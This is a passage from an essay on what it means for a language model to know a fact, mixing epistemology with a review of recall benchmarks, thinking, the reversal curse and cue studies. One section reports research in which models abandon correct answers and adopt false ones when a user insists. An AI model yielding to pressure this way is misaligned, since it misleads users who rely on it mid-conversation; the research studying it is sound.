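Four of the five definitions require some form of belief. The philosopher Colin Radford argued in 1966 that people can know things they don't believe. Ambardekar retells his example in *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*. Tom quizzes Jean, a French Canadian, on English history. Jean insists that he doesn't know any. He needs prompting, answers hesitantly and is fairly certain that he is wrong, but he gets five of the ten questions right, including the year Queen Elizabeth died, 1603. When Tom tells him this, Jean supposes he might have picked it up on a Shakespeare course. Radford thought that Jean knew the date because he remembered it, even though he didn't believe his answer.

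In *Knowing Without Believing* (2011), Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel tried five cases of this kind on ordinary readers. Most said that the characters knew the fact, but only a minority said that they believed it. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, reply that this depends on what people take "believe" to mean. In their version, Kate has memorised the date, but panics when the teacher announces that there is one minute left, and writes "1603" feeling that she is guessing. She has no active belief about the date, but she does have a standing belief, because the information is still in her memory and guides what she writes. Panic masks the belief, much as packing can stop a glass from breaking even though it is still fragile. When Rose and Schaffer reworded the surveys to ask about standing belief, the results reversed.

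Suppose the Oasis model answers "the Boardwalk" nineteen times out of twenty, but always adds that it is only guessing. Like Jean's, its answer is not a fluke and presumably comes from something in its training. We can't ask the model to remember a Shakespeare course, but an evaluator might find the training text that the answer came from.

Real models sometimes express doubt about correct answers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes asking DeepSeek-V3.1 how to make yourself sneeze. The model gave the right answer, to look into sunlight, and gave it consistently across repeated attempts, but it hedged with phrases like "not completely confident". Overconfidence is also common. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models answered only 16% to 29% of the questions correctly on a difficult multiple-choice test, while their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage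 points higher than their accuracy.

A model's stated confidence may not show whether it knows a fact. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later they saw their answers again and chose whether to show them to a user or say "I don't know". Their ratings generally predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, but the difference was only 3 to 22 percentage points. In the most cautious case, the model withheld 83% of its answers, so it must have withheld roughly two thirds or more of its correct ones.

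This result can support either side. If disowning an answer mostly reflects reluctance to commit to it, it resembles Kate's panic and needn't count against a standing belief. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes outright belief as something close to a commitment or being sure, and the cautious models lacked that commitment.

A masked belief must still show under some conditions, however. Kate would probably recall the date calmly that evening. So the evaluator should check whether the Oasis model ever stands by its answer, for example when a user plans a trip to the club or claims that the gig was at the Haçienda. If it does, the disclaimer is like Kate's panic, and the model has the belief. If its developers trained it to call every answer a guess, the disclaimer carries no information about Oasis, and we should ignore it. A model that disowns this answer in particular,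 in every situation, is harder to classify. There is little reason to credit it with belief, so anyone who still thinks it knows the answer has to agree with Radford that knowledge doesn't require belief.

Ambardekar offers a different case for Radford's side. Saraswati's textbooks never state when Elizabeth died. One puts her death in the year the "Father of New France" sailed to Canada, and another puts Samuel de Champlain's voyage a year before a treaty of 1604. She suspects that Champlain is the man meant, suspends judgement because she hates being wrong, and writes "1603" because she has to write something. Her conscious reasoning explains the answer, so we don't need to posit a hidden belief. But it is less clear that she knows the date, since she doesn't accept a step that her conclusion depends on. A model that works towards an answer and then does not endorse it would raise the same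 doubt.

All this assumes that models have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one number could represent a model's degree of belief. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, one of which was judging whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, and asked for 16 outputs on each case, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They inferred the number from some of the outputs and used it to predict others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of outputs correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less coherent.

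*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) reports a less favourable result for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Four measures of its confidence moved in different directions in the same conversations. For instance, its stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, while the probability it gave to its own wording often rose. The two results are compatible, since the models and tasks differ. All 16 of Smolin and Wilder's prompts described the case in full, so even their best results don't show that a model would behave coherently when it has to recall a fact from a different starting point.

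### Saying something without believing it

It is absurd to say, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," although both halves could be true. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed this in 1942, and the usual explanation is that people who assert something represent themselves as believing it. Jean avoids the absurdity because a quiz invites guesses. If a model states as a fact that Oasis started at the Boardwalk and then denies believing it, the absurdity seems to remain, because the model didn't offer its answer as a guess.

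In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that language models largely recognise the absurdity of sentences like Moore's. They gave 12 models such sentences, spoken by a character called Robin. The models accepted a sentence much more often when Robin was only reading its first half aloud from a worksheet (by 53 percentage points on average if they reasoned first). Most models also predicted that Robin would assert what she believed, even when it went against her evidence. But their judgements of what she meant didn't match their predictions of what she would say, and some models' written reasoning usually mentioned Moore by name. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences. So a model can apply the rule to Robin without its own statements expressing beliefs.

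Some philosophers doubt that models assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an asserter's outputs must have the function of describing things, and that others must be able to sanction the asserter. In their view, a model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. A model with further training for correctness may meet it, but others still cannot sanction the model. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) prefer an intermediate category, "proto-assertion", modelled on how children learn to assert.

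If a model's answer isn't an assertion, we can't infer that the model believes it just because people normally believe what they assert. We would need other evidence, such as Smolin and Wilder's predictions. But the model might still know the fact. People say that a dog knows where its bone is, even though dogs don't assert anything.

### Whether a small change of prompt is a nearby case

Even a justified true belief can be a matter of luck. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara gave an example around 770. Thirsty travellers see what looks like water and walk towards it. It turns out to be a mirage, but there happens to be water under a rock at the same spot. The travellers didn't know there was water there, because their belief was true only by luck. One popular response is to require that a knower could not easily have been wrong. In Ernest Sosa's 1999 version, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia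 of Philosophy, a belief is safe if it is true in all nearby possible worlds where the person holds it.

Sosa's condition, taken literally, doesn't test whether a model's answer stays the same under small changes of prompt, even if we treat those changes as the nearby worlds. The user who typed "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" could easily have typed "Where was Oasis's first gig?", but the rewording doesn't change where the gig took place. Whenever the model believes that Oasis started at the Boardwalk, the belief is true, so it meets the condition however erratic the model is. A lucky guess in mathematics also meets it, since the right answer is true in every world.

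We can repair the condition by counting false answers as well. A correct answer is then safe if the same way of answering the same question would not easily have produced a wrong one. The model that needs pig Latin and a recipe for leek soup fails this condition because it names some other club without the recipe, so its success depends on a detail that has nothing to do with Oasis. That is a good reason to consider how a model answers when the prompt changes. Users also don't know which wordings work, so a model that still answers correctly when the question is reworded is more useful to them.

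The repaired condition is easier for the original Oasis model to meet than Calderon and colleagues' rule, which also requires correct answers to the reverse questions. The model's wrong answer to the reverse question, "The Stone Roses", isn't a mistake about where Oasis started, so it doesn't make the direct answer unsafe. Its one "Haçienda" in twenty tries is more of a problem, because only the random draw had to change to produce it. If safety allows no errors in nearby cases, this model doesn't know where Oasis started. Setting the temperature to zero might remove the error, and then the model would know, with the same weights. It seems better to allow a few errors than to make knowledge depend on the temperature setting.

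A more serious objection is that nobody has a good measure of how near two prompts are. Changing "first" to "last" alters one word but changes which fact is needed to answer, while translating the prompt into Finnish alters every word and keeps the fact the same. We could count a prompt as nearby if we would expect a system that knew the fact to answer it, but then we have to decide what knowledge requires before we can apply the test. Williamson accepts that, for safety in general, we may have to decide whether someone knows before we can decide whether they are safe. This is less of a problem for him, because he isn't trying to define knowledge, than for an evaluator who wants a test.

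Near misses don't always seem to destroy knowledge, either. In an example by Juan Comesaña, Judy gives guests correct directions to a Halloween party, but the host will move the party if she sees Michael. One guest almost came dressed as Michael. He could easily have ended up with a false belief, yet he seems to know where the party is. If a model answers an ordinary question correctly, it isn't obvious that it loses the knowledge because the user nearly added an odd remark that would have made it answer wrongly. Defenders of safety can reply that such cases aren't near enough, but they still have to explain what "near enough" means.

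Rewording the question can also fail to detect the kind of luck that matters for knowledge. In a well-known example, Henry drives through a county full of fake barns and happens to look at the only real one. He correctly believes that it is a barn, but most philosophers deny that he knows it. Suppose a model answers "the Boardwalk" for every band from Manchester. It will be right about Oasis in every paraphrase and language, so the evaluator has to ask the same question about other bands to find the problem.

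## How many prompts must succeed

Evaluators have no agreed measure of how close two prompts are, but they still have to decide when a model counts as knowing a fact. They choose some prompts and apply a rule for how many the model must answer correctly. The rules range from one prompt to every prompt on a list, so the same replies can pass under one rule and fail under another.

### Starting with one question

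The fill-in-the-blank test by Petroni and colleagues used a single sentence for each fact. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), they scored models by how highly they ranked the right word. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, state a similar rule formally. A model *F* masters a piece of knowledge *k* if

*F(r) ∈ T*

where *r* is a record of *k* with the key item left out and *T* is the set of acceptable answers. If *r* is "The president of the United States in 2024 is __", then *T* contains "Biden" and "Joe Biden". Wang and colleagues allow *r* to be a question, a picture or a recording instead. But they don't say what follows if the model fills the gap in one of these forms and not in another.

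Jiang and colleagues, in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), got more correct answers out of the same models by using other prompts. By combining several, they raised the accuracy of BERT-large, a model from 2018, to 43.7%. They concluded that hand-written prompts give "a somewhat weak lower bound" on what a model knows. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) explains that a relation can usually be expressed in more than one way, so a model that fails with one sentence might succeed with another.

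But the score is a lower bound only if success with some other prompt would also count as knowledge. If a model has to get every prompt right, the same score is an upper bound, because a model that answers this prompt correctly may still fail on others.

### Some, average and all

Suppose an evaluator asks a new invented model four questions about Oasis and the Boardwalk, many times each. Two are direct questions in different words, and two are reverse questions. The evaluator then repeats the test with thinking, which means that the model writes text to work towards an answer before giving it. These are the shares of correct replies:

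| Question | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, first wording | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Direct, second wording | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Reverse, first wording | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Reverse, second wording | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Let *g(q)* be the share for question *q*, as before, and let the threshold *τ* be 0.5. The model knows the fact

- by the "some" rule if its highest *g(q)* is above *τ*
- by the "average" rule if the mean of its *g(q)* is above *τ*
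- by the "all" rule if its lowest *g(q)* is above *τ*.

Without thinking, the highest share is 0.8, so the model counts as knowing the fact under the "some" rule. It doesn't under the "average" or "all" rules, because the mean is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.0) / 4 = 0.375 and the lowest share is zero. With thinking, the mean rises to 0.8 and the lowest share to 0.6, so the model counts as knowing the fact under all three rules.

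Adding a question can only help the model under the "some" rule, can only hurt it under "all", and can do either under "average". If the evaluator adds ten more wordings of the direct question, and the model gets each right 70% of the time without thinking, the mean becomes 8.5 / 14, or about 0.61. The model then counts as knowing the fact, although it is no better at reverse questions. An average is informative only if the mix of questions represents something, such as what users ask.

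### A benchmark with ten questions per fact

Calderon and colleagues apply "some" and "all" to different sets of prompts. They want to distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that has it but can't retrieve it, since the two call for different remedies. Their definitions are:

- A model encodes a fact if *g(q)* > 0.5 for some prompt *q* that resembles the text where the fact appeared.
- A model knows a fact if *g(q)* > 0.5 for all of four ordinary questions about it.

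The WikiProfile benchmark contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions for each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. Two prompts test whether a model encodes this fact. The first gives the model the start of the article, stopping just before Paterson's name, and has it continue. The second gives nearly the same passage and then asks for the bassist's name. Four ordinary questions have no passage. Two ask for the bassist and two for the band. In each pair, one question stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other sounds more like something a person would ask. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

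The reverse questions needed the most care. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two names in a sentence doesn't always produce a fair reverse question, because the original fact may not support it. For example, the film *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, but other films could have premiered there too. Calderon and colleagues therefore added the director's name when they asked for the film. They discarded a fact if any of its questions failed their web-search check for ambiguity. They also checked that the direct and reverse questions formed a proper pair, which removed 31.5% of the facts that reached that stage.

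They tested 13 models with and without thinking and collected eight replies to each question, about 4.5 million in all. The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts without thinking. This table shows how the facts divide up for four of the models, in percent:

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded but not recalled | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled without thinking |
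|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| Gemma3-27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma3-1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A fifth, much smaller group contains facts for which a model failed both encoding tests but answered correctly with thinking. The model may have worked out the answer from other facts, or the tests may have missed something it had encoded.

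The larger of the two Gemma models has about 27 times as many weights as the smaller. It encodes far more facts, but the share of facts that it encodes and can't recall is also larger, at 32% compared with 13%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, rather than storage, is now the main obstacle for strong models.

This result comes partly from their definitions. A model needs one success in two tries to count as encoding a fact but four in four to count as knowing it, so some gap would appear even if its mistakes were random. The conclusion is convincing mainly because the mistakes are concentrated in rare facts and reverse questions.

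### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. GPT-5 encoded 91% of the rare facts and 98% of the popular ones. Among the facts it encoded, it recalled only 53% of the rare ones without thinking, against 78% of the popular ones. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that models fail on rare facts because they never learned them. That explanation still fits the smallest models, but GPT-5 mostly fails at recalling facts it has already encoded, when it has to answer without the original text.

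### Reverse questions

The Oasis case is an example of what Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse. A model that learns a fact in one direction often can't answer a question in the other. GPT-5 answered the direct questions for 83% of the facts it encoded and the reverse questions for 74%. Only one of the 13 models, Gemini-2.5-Flash, did about equally well on both.

The gap disappeared when the models could choose from four options. GPT-5 got the reverse questions right for 91% of the facts and the direct ones for 86%, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have the association in both directions and can recognise an answer they can't produce.

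The first half of that inference is doubtful, because a list of options lets a model use the direct association to answer a reverse question. If a model is asked which of four bands Bobby Paterson formed, it can recall each band's bassist, so it would find Love and Money even if it could go only from bands to bassists. The multiple-choice results therefore show that the model has the fact in a usable form, but not that it has a link from the bassist to the band.

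Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found evidence that the two directions are separate. They studied training methods that make models better at reverse questions, such as having the model restore words hidden anywhere in a text. These methods worked only when training explicitly made the model predict the item that a reverse question asks for. They also found little sign in the models' internal activity of a single representation serving both directions, and it looked more as if the models had stored a separate entry for each.

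If that also holds for ordinary models, a model that fails the reverse question about Oasis may be missing an entry. That wouldn't mean the model is missing a fact, any more than having no entries by number means a telephone directory is missing facts. But someone who counts each direction as a separate proposition can cite the two entries as support.

### What thinking adds

Thinking helps models recall the facts in WikiProfile, which is surprising because none of them takes any reasoning to state. In models designed to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but had failed to recall directly, and only 5–20% of the facts they didn't encode. This suggests that thinking mostly retrieves facts the model already encodes. Calderon and colleagues also found that thinking made the models' replies to a question more consistently correct, which is evidence that it doesn't help by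 making the replies more varied and so giving the model more chances to hit on the right one.

Thinking helped most where recall was worst. GPT-5 gained 19 percentage points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap from nine points to two. This may be because thinking lets a model list options for itself. For example, it could name some Manchester bands, recall where each one started, and stop at Oasis.

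Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the cause by switching thinking on and off in three models. Their measure, called pass@k, is a "some" rule for repeated tries: the chance that at least one of *k* replies is correct. If each reply is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

Requiring only one correct reply in 100 tries is very lenient. The first Oasis model answered the reverse question correctly about 5% of the time, so its chance of at least one correct reply in 100 tries is over 99%. Yet thinking raised the scores of all three models at 100 tries, and in some cases nearly doubled them. So without thinking, the models rarely produced some of the correct answers even once in 100 tries.

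Part of the benefit of thinking came from the extra computation before the answer. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the thinking of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. But accuracy fell again when the filler was very long, and filler never helped as much as real thinking.

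The rest of the benefit of thinking seems to come from recalling related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking switched off, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then collected the facts from its thinking, removed the statement that gave the answer, and supplied the others as a list with thinking switched off. The model again answered Birendra, and across the test questions such lists recovered most of the benefit of thinking.

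The related facts can also be wrong. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the thinking was right, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Harder questions probably cause both kinds of error, which would explain some of the difference. A smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared replies to the same question.

Whether to allow thinking depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. People also search their memories, and we would still say a fan knows where Oasis started if it takes them ten seconds to remember. But a model may use thinking to work out something it never stored, so Calderon and colleagues exclude it from their tests of encoding. Thinking also takes time and computing power, which matters when a model has to mention hundreds of facts in a long document.

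"With thinking" also covers more than one condition. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that telling one model to think step by step raised its recall by about one percentage point, even though it had already been trained to think. The same instruction didn't help with mathematics. They also showed that further training can make models better at retrieving facts, so a model that fails with thinking may succeed after such training, with much the same facts in its weights.

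### When any equivalent prompt will do

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the "some" rule to sort wrong answers. They start with a question that a model has got wrong and ask it again with different wordings, instructions and sampling settings, none of which adds a hint. They then give the question one of three labels:

- semantic illusion, if the model answers correctly at least once
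- expressed uncertainty, if it never answers correctly but says at least once that it isn't sure
- confabulation, if it is confidently wrong every time.

Kim and colleagues call a model's knowledge accessible if any of the equivalent prompts gets the correct answer. The term comes from psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", even though they know it was Noah.

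The tests used two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. With about ten paraphrases, 62% of the wrong answers were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Adding an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain cut confabulations to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty to 32%, while semantic illusions barely changed, at 64%. The instruction therefore changed how the models responded when they couldn't retrieve a fact, with little effect on how many facts they could retrieve.

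Ten paraphrases were enough to produce fairly stable labels, which agreed well with those from the full set of 30 (a score of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But Kim and colleagues point out that the labels always depend on which prompts someone has tried. More prompts can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, because a correct answer still counts even if later prompts fail. The share of confabulations is therefore an upper limit on the share of facts the model can't reach.

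A label can be stable even when the search has missed wordings that work. If a model answers correctly under 13% of wordings, ten independent tries will all fail about a quarter of the time, and 30 will all fail less than 2% of the time. But if only 1% of wordings work, 30 tries will all fail about three-quarters of the time. The model that needs pig Latin and leek soup would almost certainly be labeled "confabulation" whether it was tested with ten paraphrases or 30.

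The 13% is realistic: among questions labelled semantic illusions, the median share of the 30 paraphrases that worked was 13% for Llama and 17% for Gemma. The typical "accessible" fact therefore came out in only four or five of the 30 wordings. Under both the "average" and "all" rules, the model would not count as knowing it.

Some of these successes may also be luck. Kim and colleagues accept a single correct reply, whereas Calderon and colleagues require more than half the replies to a prompt to be correct. A model that guesses each time among ten plausible answers has a 96% chance of being right at least once in 30 tries. Still, the labels help predict which errors can be corrected. Kim and colleagues tried seven existing methods that use signs of uncertainty to catch errors. Without access to the paraphrases or labels, these methods corrected about 30% of the flagged semantic illusions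 but only 4% of the flagged confabulations.

Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect of wording in any of 104 statistical comparisons. The two results can be reconciled because those comparisons concern a model's overall success rate with Wikipedia's wording and with natural wording. If a model gets facts A and B right in one wording and facts B and C right in the other, its success rate is the same even though its answers on two of the three facts have changed. Kim and colleagues look at each question separately, and only at questions the model first got wrong, so they would detect a change from wrong to right.

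### Recall after pressure

All these prompts start a fresh conversation, but users often ask questions in the middle of one. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested what happens after a user talks a model into a false answer. They began with facts that a model got right in both of two wordings. The user then contradicted the model, asserted a particular wrong answer, insisted, and finally appealed to an authority. When the model first accepted the wrong answer, Dutta and colleagues saved the conversation and tried several ways of continuing it.

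Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, gave in to pressure on 300 of the 313 facts it had got right. In a later experiment, researchers took 46 conversations in which it had given in and asked it the original question again, always in the same words. With the whole conversation still in the prompt, it answered correctly 16 times. When they replaced the conversation with the original question and a neutral acknowledgement, it answered correctly 42 times. The weights were the same in both cases, so the pressure hadn't erased the facts.

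A 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model gave in on 62 of 67 facts, almost as readily as Llama, but then answered correctly all 62 times when asked again in the same conversation. The rate of giving in alone would make these two models look alike. That rate also depended on how the user applied pressure, and twelve other wordings lowered it by an average of 13 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model.

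Under an "all" rule that included such conversations, Llama would know at most 13 of the 313 facts. That seems too harsh. A person who gives in to an insistent friend may still know the right answer, and the model's success in a fresh conversation is good evidence that it still has the fact. Ignoring the failures would be just as misleading, because someone who relies on the model halfway through an argument gets the wrong answer. But a failure doesn't always mean that the model now holds the false view. In 126 conversations with five models, the models answered correctly after pressure 68 times, repeated the false answer 20 times, and declined to answer or hedged 36 times.

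Starting afresh isn't a safe remedy either. Dutta and colleagues had two models answer again without the conversation whenever they changed an answer. This reduced the cases where a model kept to the false answer from two in 200 to none. But on a separate set of 200 cases where the user's correction was right, correct answers fell from 163 to zero, because the fresh start also discarded the good evidence.

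### Choosing the prompts and the threshold

Whether a model must succeed on all prompts or only on some prompt, the rule depends on a list of fair prompts. Without one, almost any model could fail the "all prompts" rule because of pressure or an odd instruction, and an irrelevant prompt could satisfy the "some prompt" rule. The choice of prompts can matter as much as the choice of rule. For example, with thinking turned off, Gemini-3-Pro counted as knowing 72% of the WikiProfile facts. In nearly half of the remaining cases it failed only on the reverse questions, so dropping those questions would have raised the figure to about 85%.

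Calderon and colleagues justify their list by arguing that knowledge should survive superficial changes. This is a good reason to include rewordings but a weaker one to include reverse questions, because reversing a question changes what the model has to retrieve. It is better to choose prompts by their intended use, as in Austin's account of knowledge. Reverse questions matter for a guide to Manchester's clubs but hardly at all for an app about band histories. Calderon and colleagues say that they test only wording and direction, and that there are other ways to ask about a fact.

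Calderon and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 is easy to justify, because above it a correct answer is more likely than a wrong one. But a model can be wrong 49% of the time and still pass. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cuts the share of facts that Gemini-3-Pro knows without thinking from 72% to 53%. For Gemini-3-Flash, a cheaper model in the same family, the share falls only from 73% to 69%, because its replies vary less. The two models therefore look equally knowledgeable at the lower threshold, but Flash is well ahead at the higher one. Calderon and colleagues tried several thresholds and found that their main conclusions held, including the large number of recall failures, but a comparison between two particular models may depend on the threshold.

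In the Oasis example with thinking, a threshold of 0.7 would change the "all" verdict, because the model gets one reverse question right only 60% of the time. Someone printing a guidebook might want a much higher threshold, since nobody can correct the book afterwards. A fan who can check the answer might be happy with 0.5.

Refusals also complicate the threshold. The grade excludes replies that don't attempt an answer, so a model that declines seven times and answers correctly once gets a perfect score. Such replies are rare in WikiProfile, but evaluators testing a cautious model should report how often it answers as well as how often it is right.

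Eight replies are also few for judging a single fact. If a model's true success rate on a question is 60%, it will give at least five correct replies out of eight only 59% of the time. With thinking, the Oasis model passes the "all" rule at a threshold of 0.5, but an evaluator who collected eight replies to each of the four questions would find this only a little over half the time. Much of this noise averages out over 2,150 facts, and Calderon and colleagues estimate that eight replies measure the overall pass rate on a task to within about half a percentage point. But to judge Oasis alone, the evaluator would need many more replies.

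## When the prompt supplies the answer

Suppose an evaluator types, "Repeat this sentence: Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk." Almost any language model will repeat it, even if nothing in its training data mentioned Oasis. If every prompt counts and one success is enough, the model counts as knowing where Oasis first played, along with every other truth that someone could type after "Repeat this sentence". It will just as readily repeat a falsehood, such as that Oasis played their first gig at the Haçienda.

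This problem differs from the one with the pig Latin and leek soup prompt, which was bizarre but contained no hint about the Boardwalk. "Repeat this sentence" is an ordinary request that contains the whole answer. A list of fair prompts therefore needs a limit on how much of the answer each prompt can reveal, even if every prompt is a natural thing to ask.

### What a prompt may contain

Banning every prompt that contains the answer would rule out yes-or-no questions, which seem fair. The invented model answers "yes" when asked whether the famous band that started at the Boardwalk was Oasis, and "no" when asked whether it was The Stone Roses. The evaluator typed both names, but the model's answers depend on which claim is true, whereas in the "repeat" case the reply depends only on what the evaluator typed.

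A better test is to put a false answer into the same prompt and see whether the model produces it as readily. If it does, its original correct answer is no evidence of knowledge. The test also works for prompts that hint at the answer without stating it. A model with no information about the gig might say "the Boardwalk" if the question added that the club shares its name with a wooden path beside a beach. But it would say "the Haçienda" if the hint were about a Spanish word for an estate.

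Researchers who study whether models memorise whole passages have the same problem. One definition counts a passage as memorised if some prompt makes the model produce it. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, object that the prompt could simply tell the model to repeat the passage. They propose a ratio instead:

*ACR = length of the passage / length of the shortest prompt that produces it exactly*

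If a ten-token prompt is enough to produce a 100-token passage, the ratio is 10. They count a passage as memorised if the ratio is above 1, which excludes "repeat" prompts because those are longer than the passage. They admit that "count from 1 to 1000" also gets a very high ratio, but set such cases aside because they are mainly interested in creative works.

This rule doesn't help much with facts, because "the Boardwalk" is shorter than almost any question about it. Length is also a poor guide to how much a prompt gives away. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) describes training a single vector, the list of numbers that normally stands for one token, until it made Llama 3.1 8B reproduce a chosen text of up to 1,568 tokens. The model could also reproduce nearly 800 random tokens from a single vector. It could not have memorised those, so the vector must have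 carried them.

Short prompts made of ordinary tokens can also control a model's output. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a model continue a piece of Wikipedia text with a particular token. For at least 97% of the texts, they found a prompt that produced the correct next token. Prompts of four tokens or fewer could sometimes make one of the least likely next tokens the most likely. So if a search finds a gibberish prompt that makes a model say "the Boardwalk", the evaluator should run the same search for "the Haçienda" before concluding anything about what the model knows.

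A search over prompts can supply the answer even when none of the prompts contains a hint. Suppose a model knows nothing about Oasis's first gig and names one of fifty Manchester clubs at random, with a new random choice for each recipe placed before the question. An evaluator who tries 300 recipes has a better than 99% chance of finding one that produces "the Boardwalk". The recipe contains no information about Oasis, but the evaluator used the answer to pick it. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases added no hints, which is sensible but wouldn't catch this problem. The evaluator has to choose the prompt in advance, or choose it using some facts and test it on others.

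### The first letter of a missing word

Some prompts give away only part of the answer. People who can't think of a word often get it when told the first letter, and we usually say they knew the word all along. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding this kind of hint, or cue, to a question also works on language models.

They collected 2,406 dictionary definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, and asked six models from 2024 for the word each one defined. They left out proper names and used reworded definitions, so that a model couldn't succeed by completing a dictionary entry it had seen in training. Each model had 21 attempts at each word. Depending on the model, all 21 failed for 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese ones.

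The models could pick out most of these words from four options, but a model can do that by working out which option best fits the definition. When Xia and colleagues replaced the right word with a decoy that partly fitted, the models consistently chose the decoy 28–41% of the time. The researchers therefore relied on a test without options. They gave the model the word's first letter, or its first character in Chinese, took 20 more samples, and counted the word as recovered if it appeared in any of them.

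Some words would have appeared in 20 more samples anyway, so the researchers also ran a plain retry, with the same question and no cue, and another test with a wrong first letter or character. These are the shares of words recovered:

| Condition | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without a cue | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

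The correct cue therefore added about 50 percentage points in English and 30 in Chinese. A wrong cue did worse than no cue.

In one unusually clear case, the definition described the belief that countries should manage their foreign relations without consulting others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times. It chose "unilateralism" from four options in every order the researchers tried, and it produced the word in all 20 samples when they told it the first letter was "u". It never produced the word when they simply asked it to try again or gave it a wrong first letter. When the researchers rejected its first answer and asked whether the word was on the tip of its tongue, the model replied that it didn't know the word. In general, the researchers couldn't use such reports to tell which words models could recognise.

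The letter gave a gain of about 50 points even on definitions with only one good answer, so it wasn't just showing which of several suitable words the researchers wanted. Three annotators checked the English failures by hand and confirmed that 330 of 640 definitions were of this kind.

The letter also didn't make the models produce just any word that began with it. When the researchers gave the first letter or character of a made-up word, the models produced that word in none of 1,600 English trials and one of 1,596 Chinese trials. The researchers also tried cues for decoys, real words that didn't answer the definition. The English decoys appeared 14–21% of the time, compared with 53–73% for the right words on the same definitions. With stricter scoring, the right words still appeared two to three times as often as the decoys in English, and 1.6 to 2 times as often in Chinese.

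However, Xia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models retrieved the word or searched for one that fitted both the definition and the letter. A search among real words would also skip made-up ones and favor the right word over a decoy that fitted the definition less well. The most useful comparison is therefore between right words and decoys that fitted about equally well. In English, the right words still did better by 29 points, but this estimate comes from only 44 words and has an error range of 8 to 48 points. In Chinese, there was almost no difference.

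An access table can record the result without settling this question. "Unilateralism" goes in the row for the definition plus the word's first letter, but not in the row for the definition alone.

### How much a letter gives away

We can measure a cue in bits, where one bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. Picking one word out of 20,000 equally likely ones takes

*log₂ 20,000 ≈ 14.3 bits*

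A first letter gives at most log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits on average, and less in practice because some letters begin many more words than others. That leaves about 9.6 bits, equivalent to a choice among roughly 770 words. Someone who knew only the letter and made 20 different guesses would be right less than 3% of the time. The models recovered 62% of the English words, so the rest of the information must have come from the definition and whatever the model knew about words.

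This doesn't mean the model had already found the word. Suppose the definition and the model's knowledge of English narrow the choice to 20 equally likely words. Choosing among them takes only 4.3 bits, and a letter could supply nearly all of that. The model would have contributed a lot, but mostly by understanding the definition and knowing which words exist.

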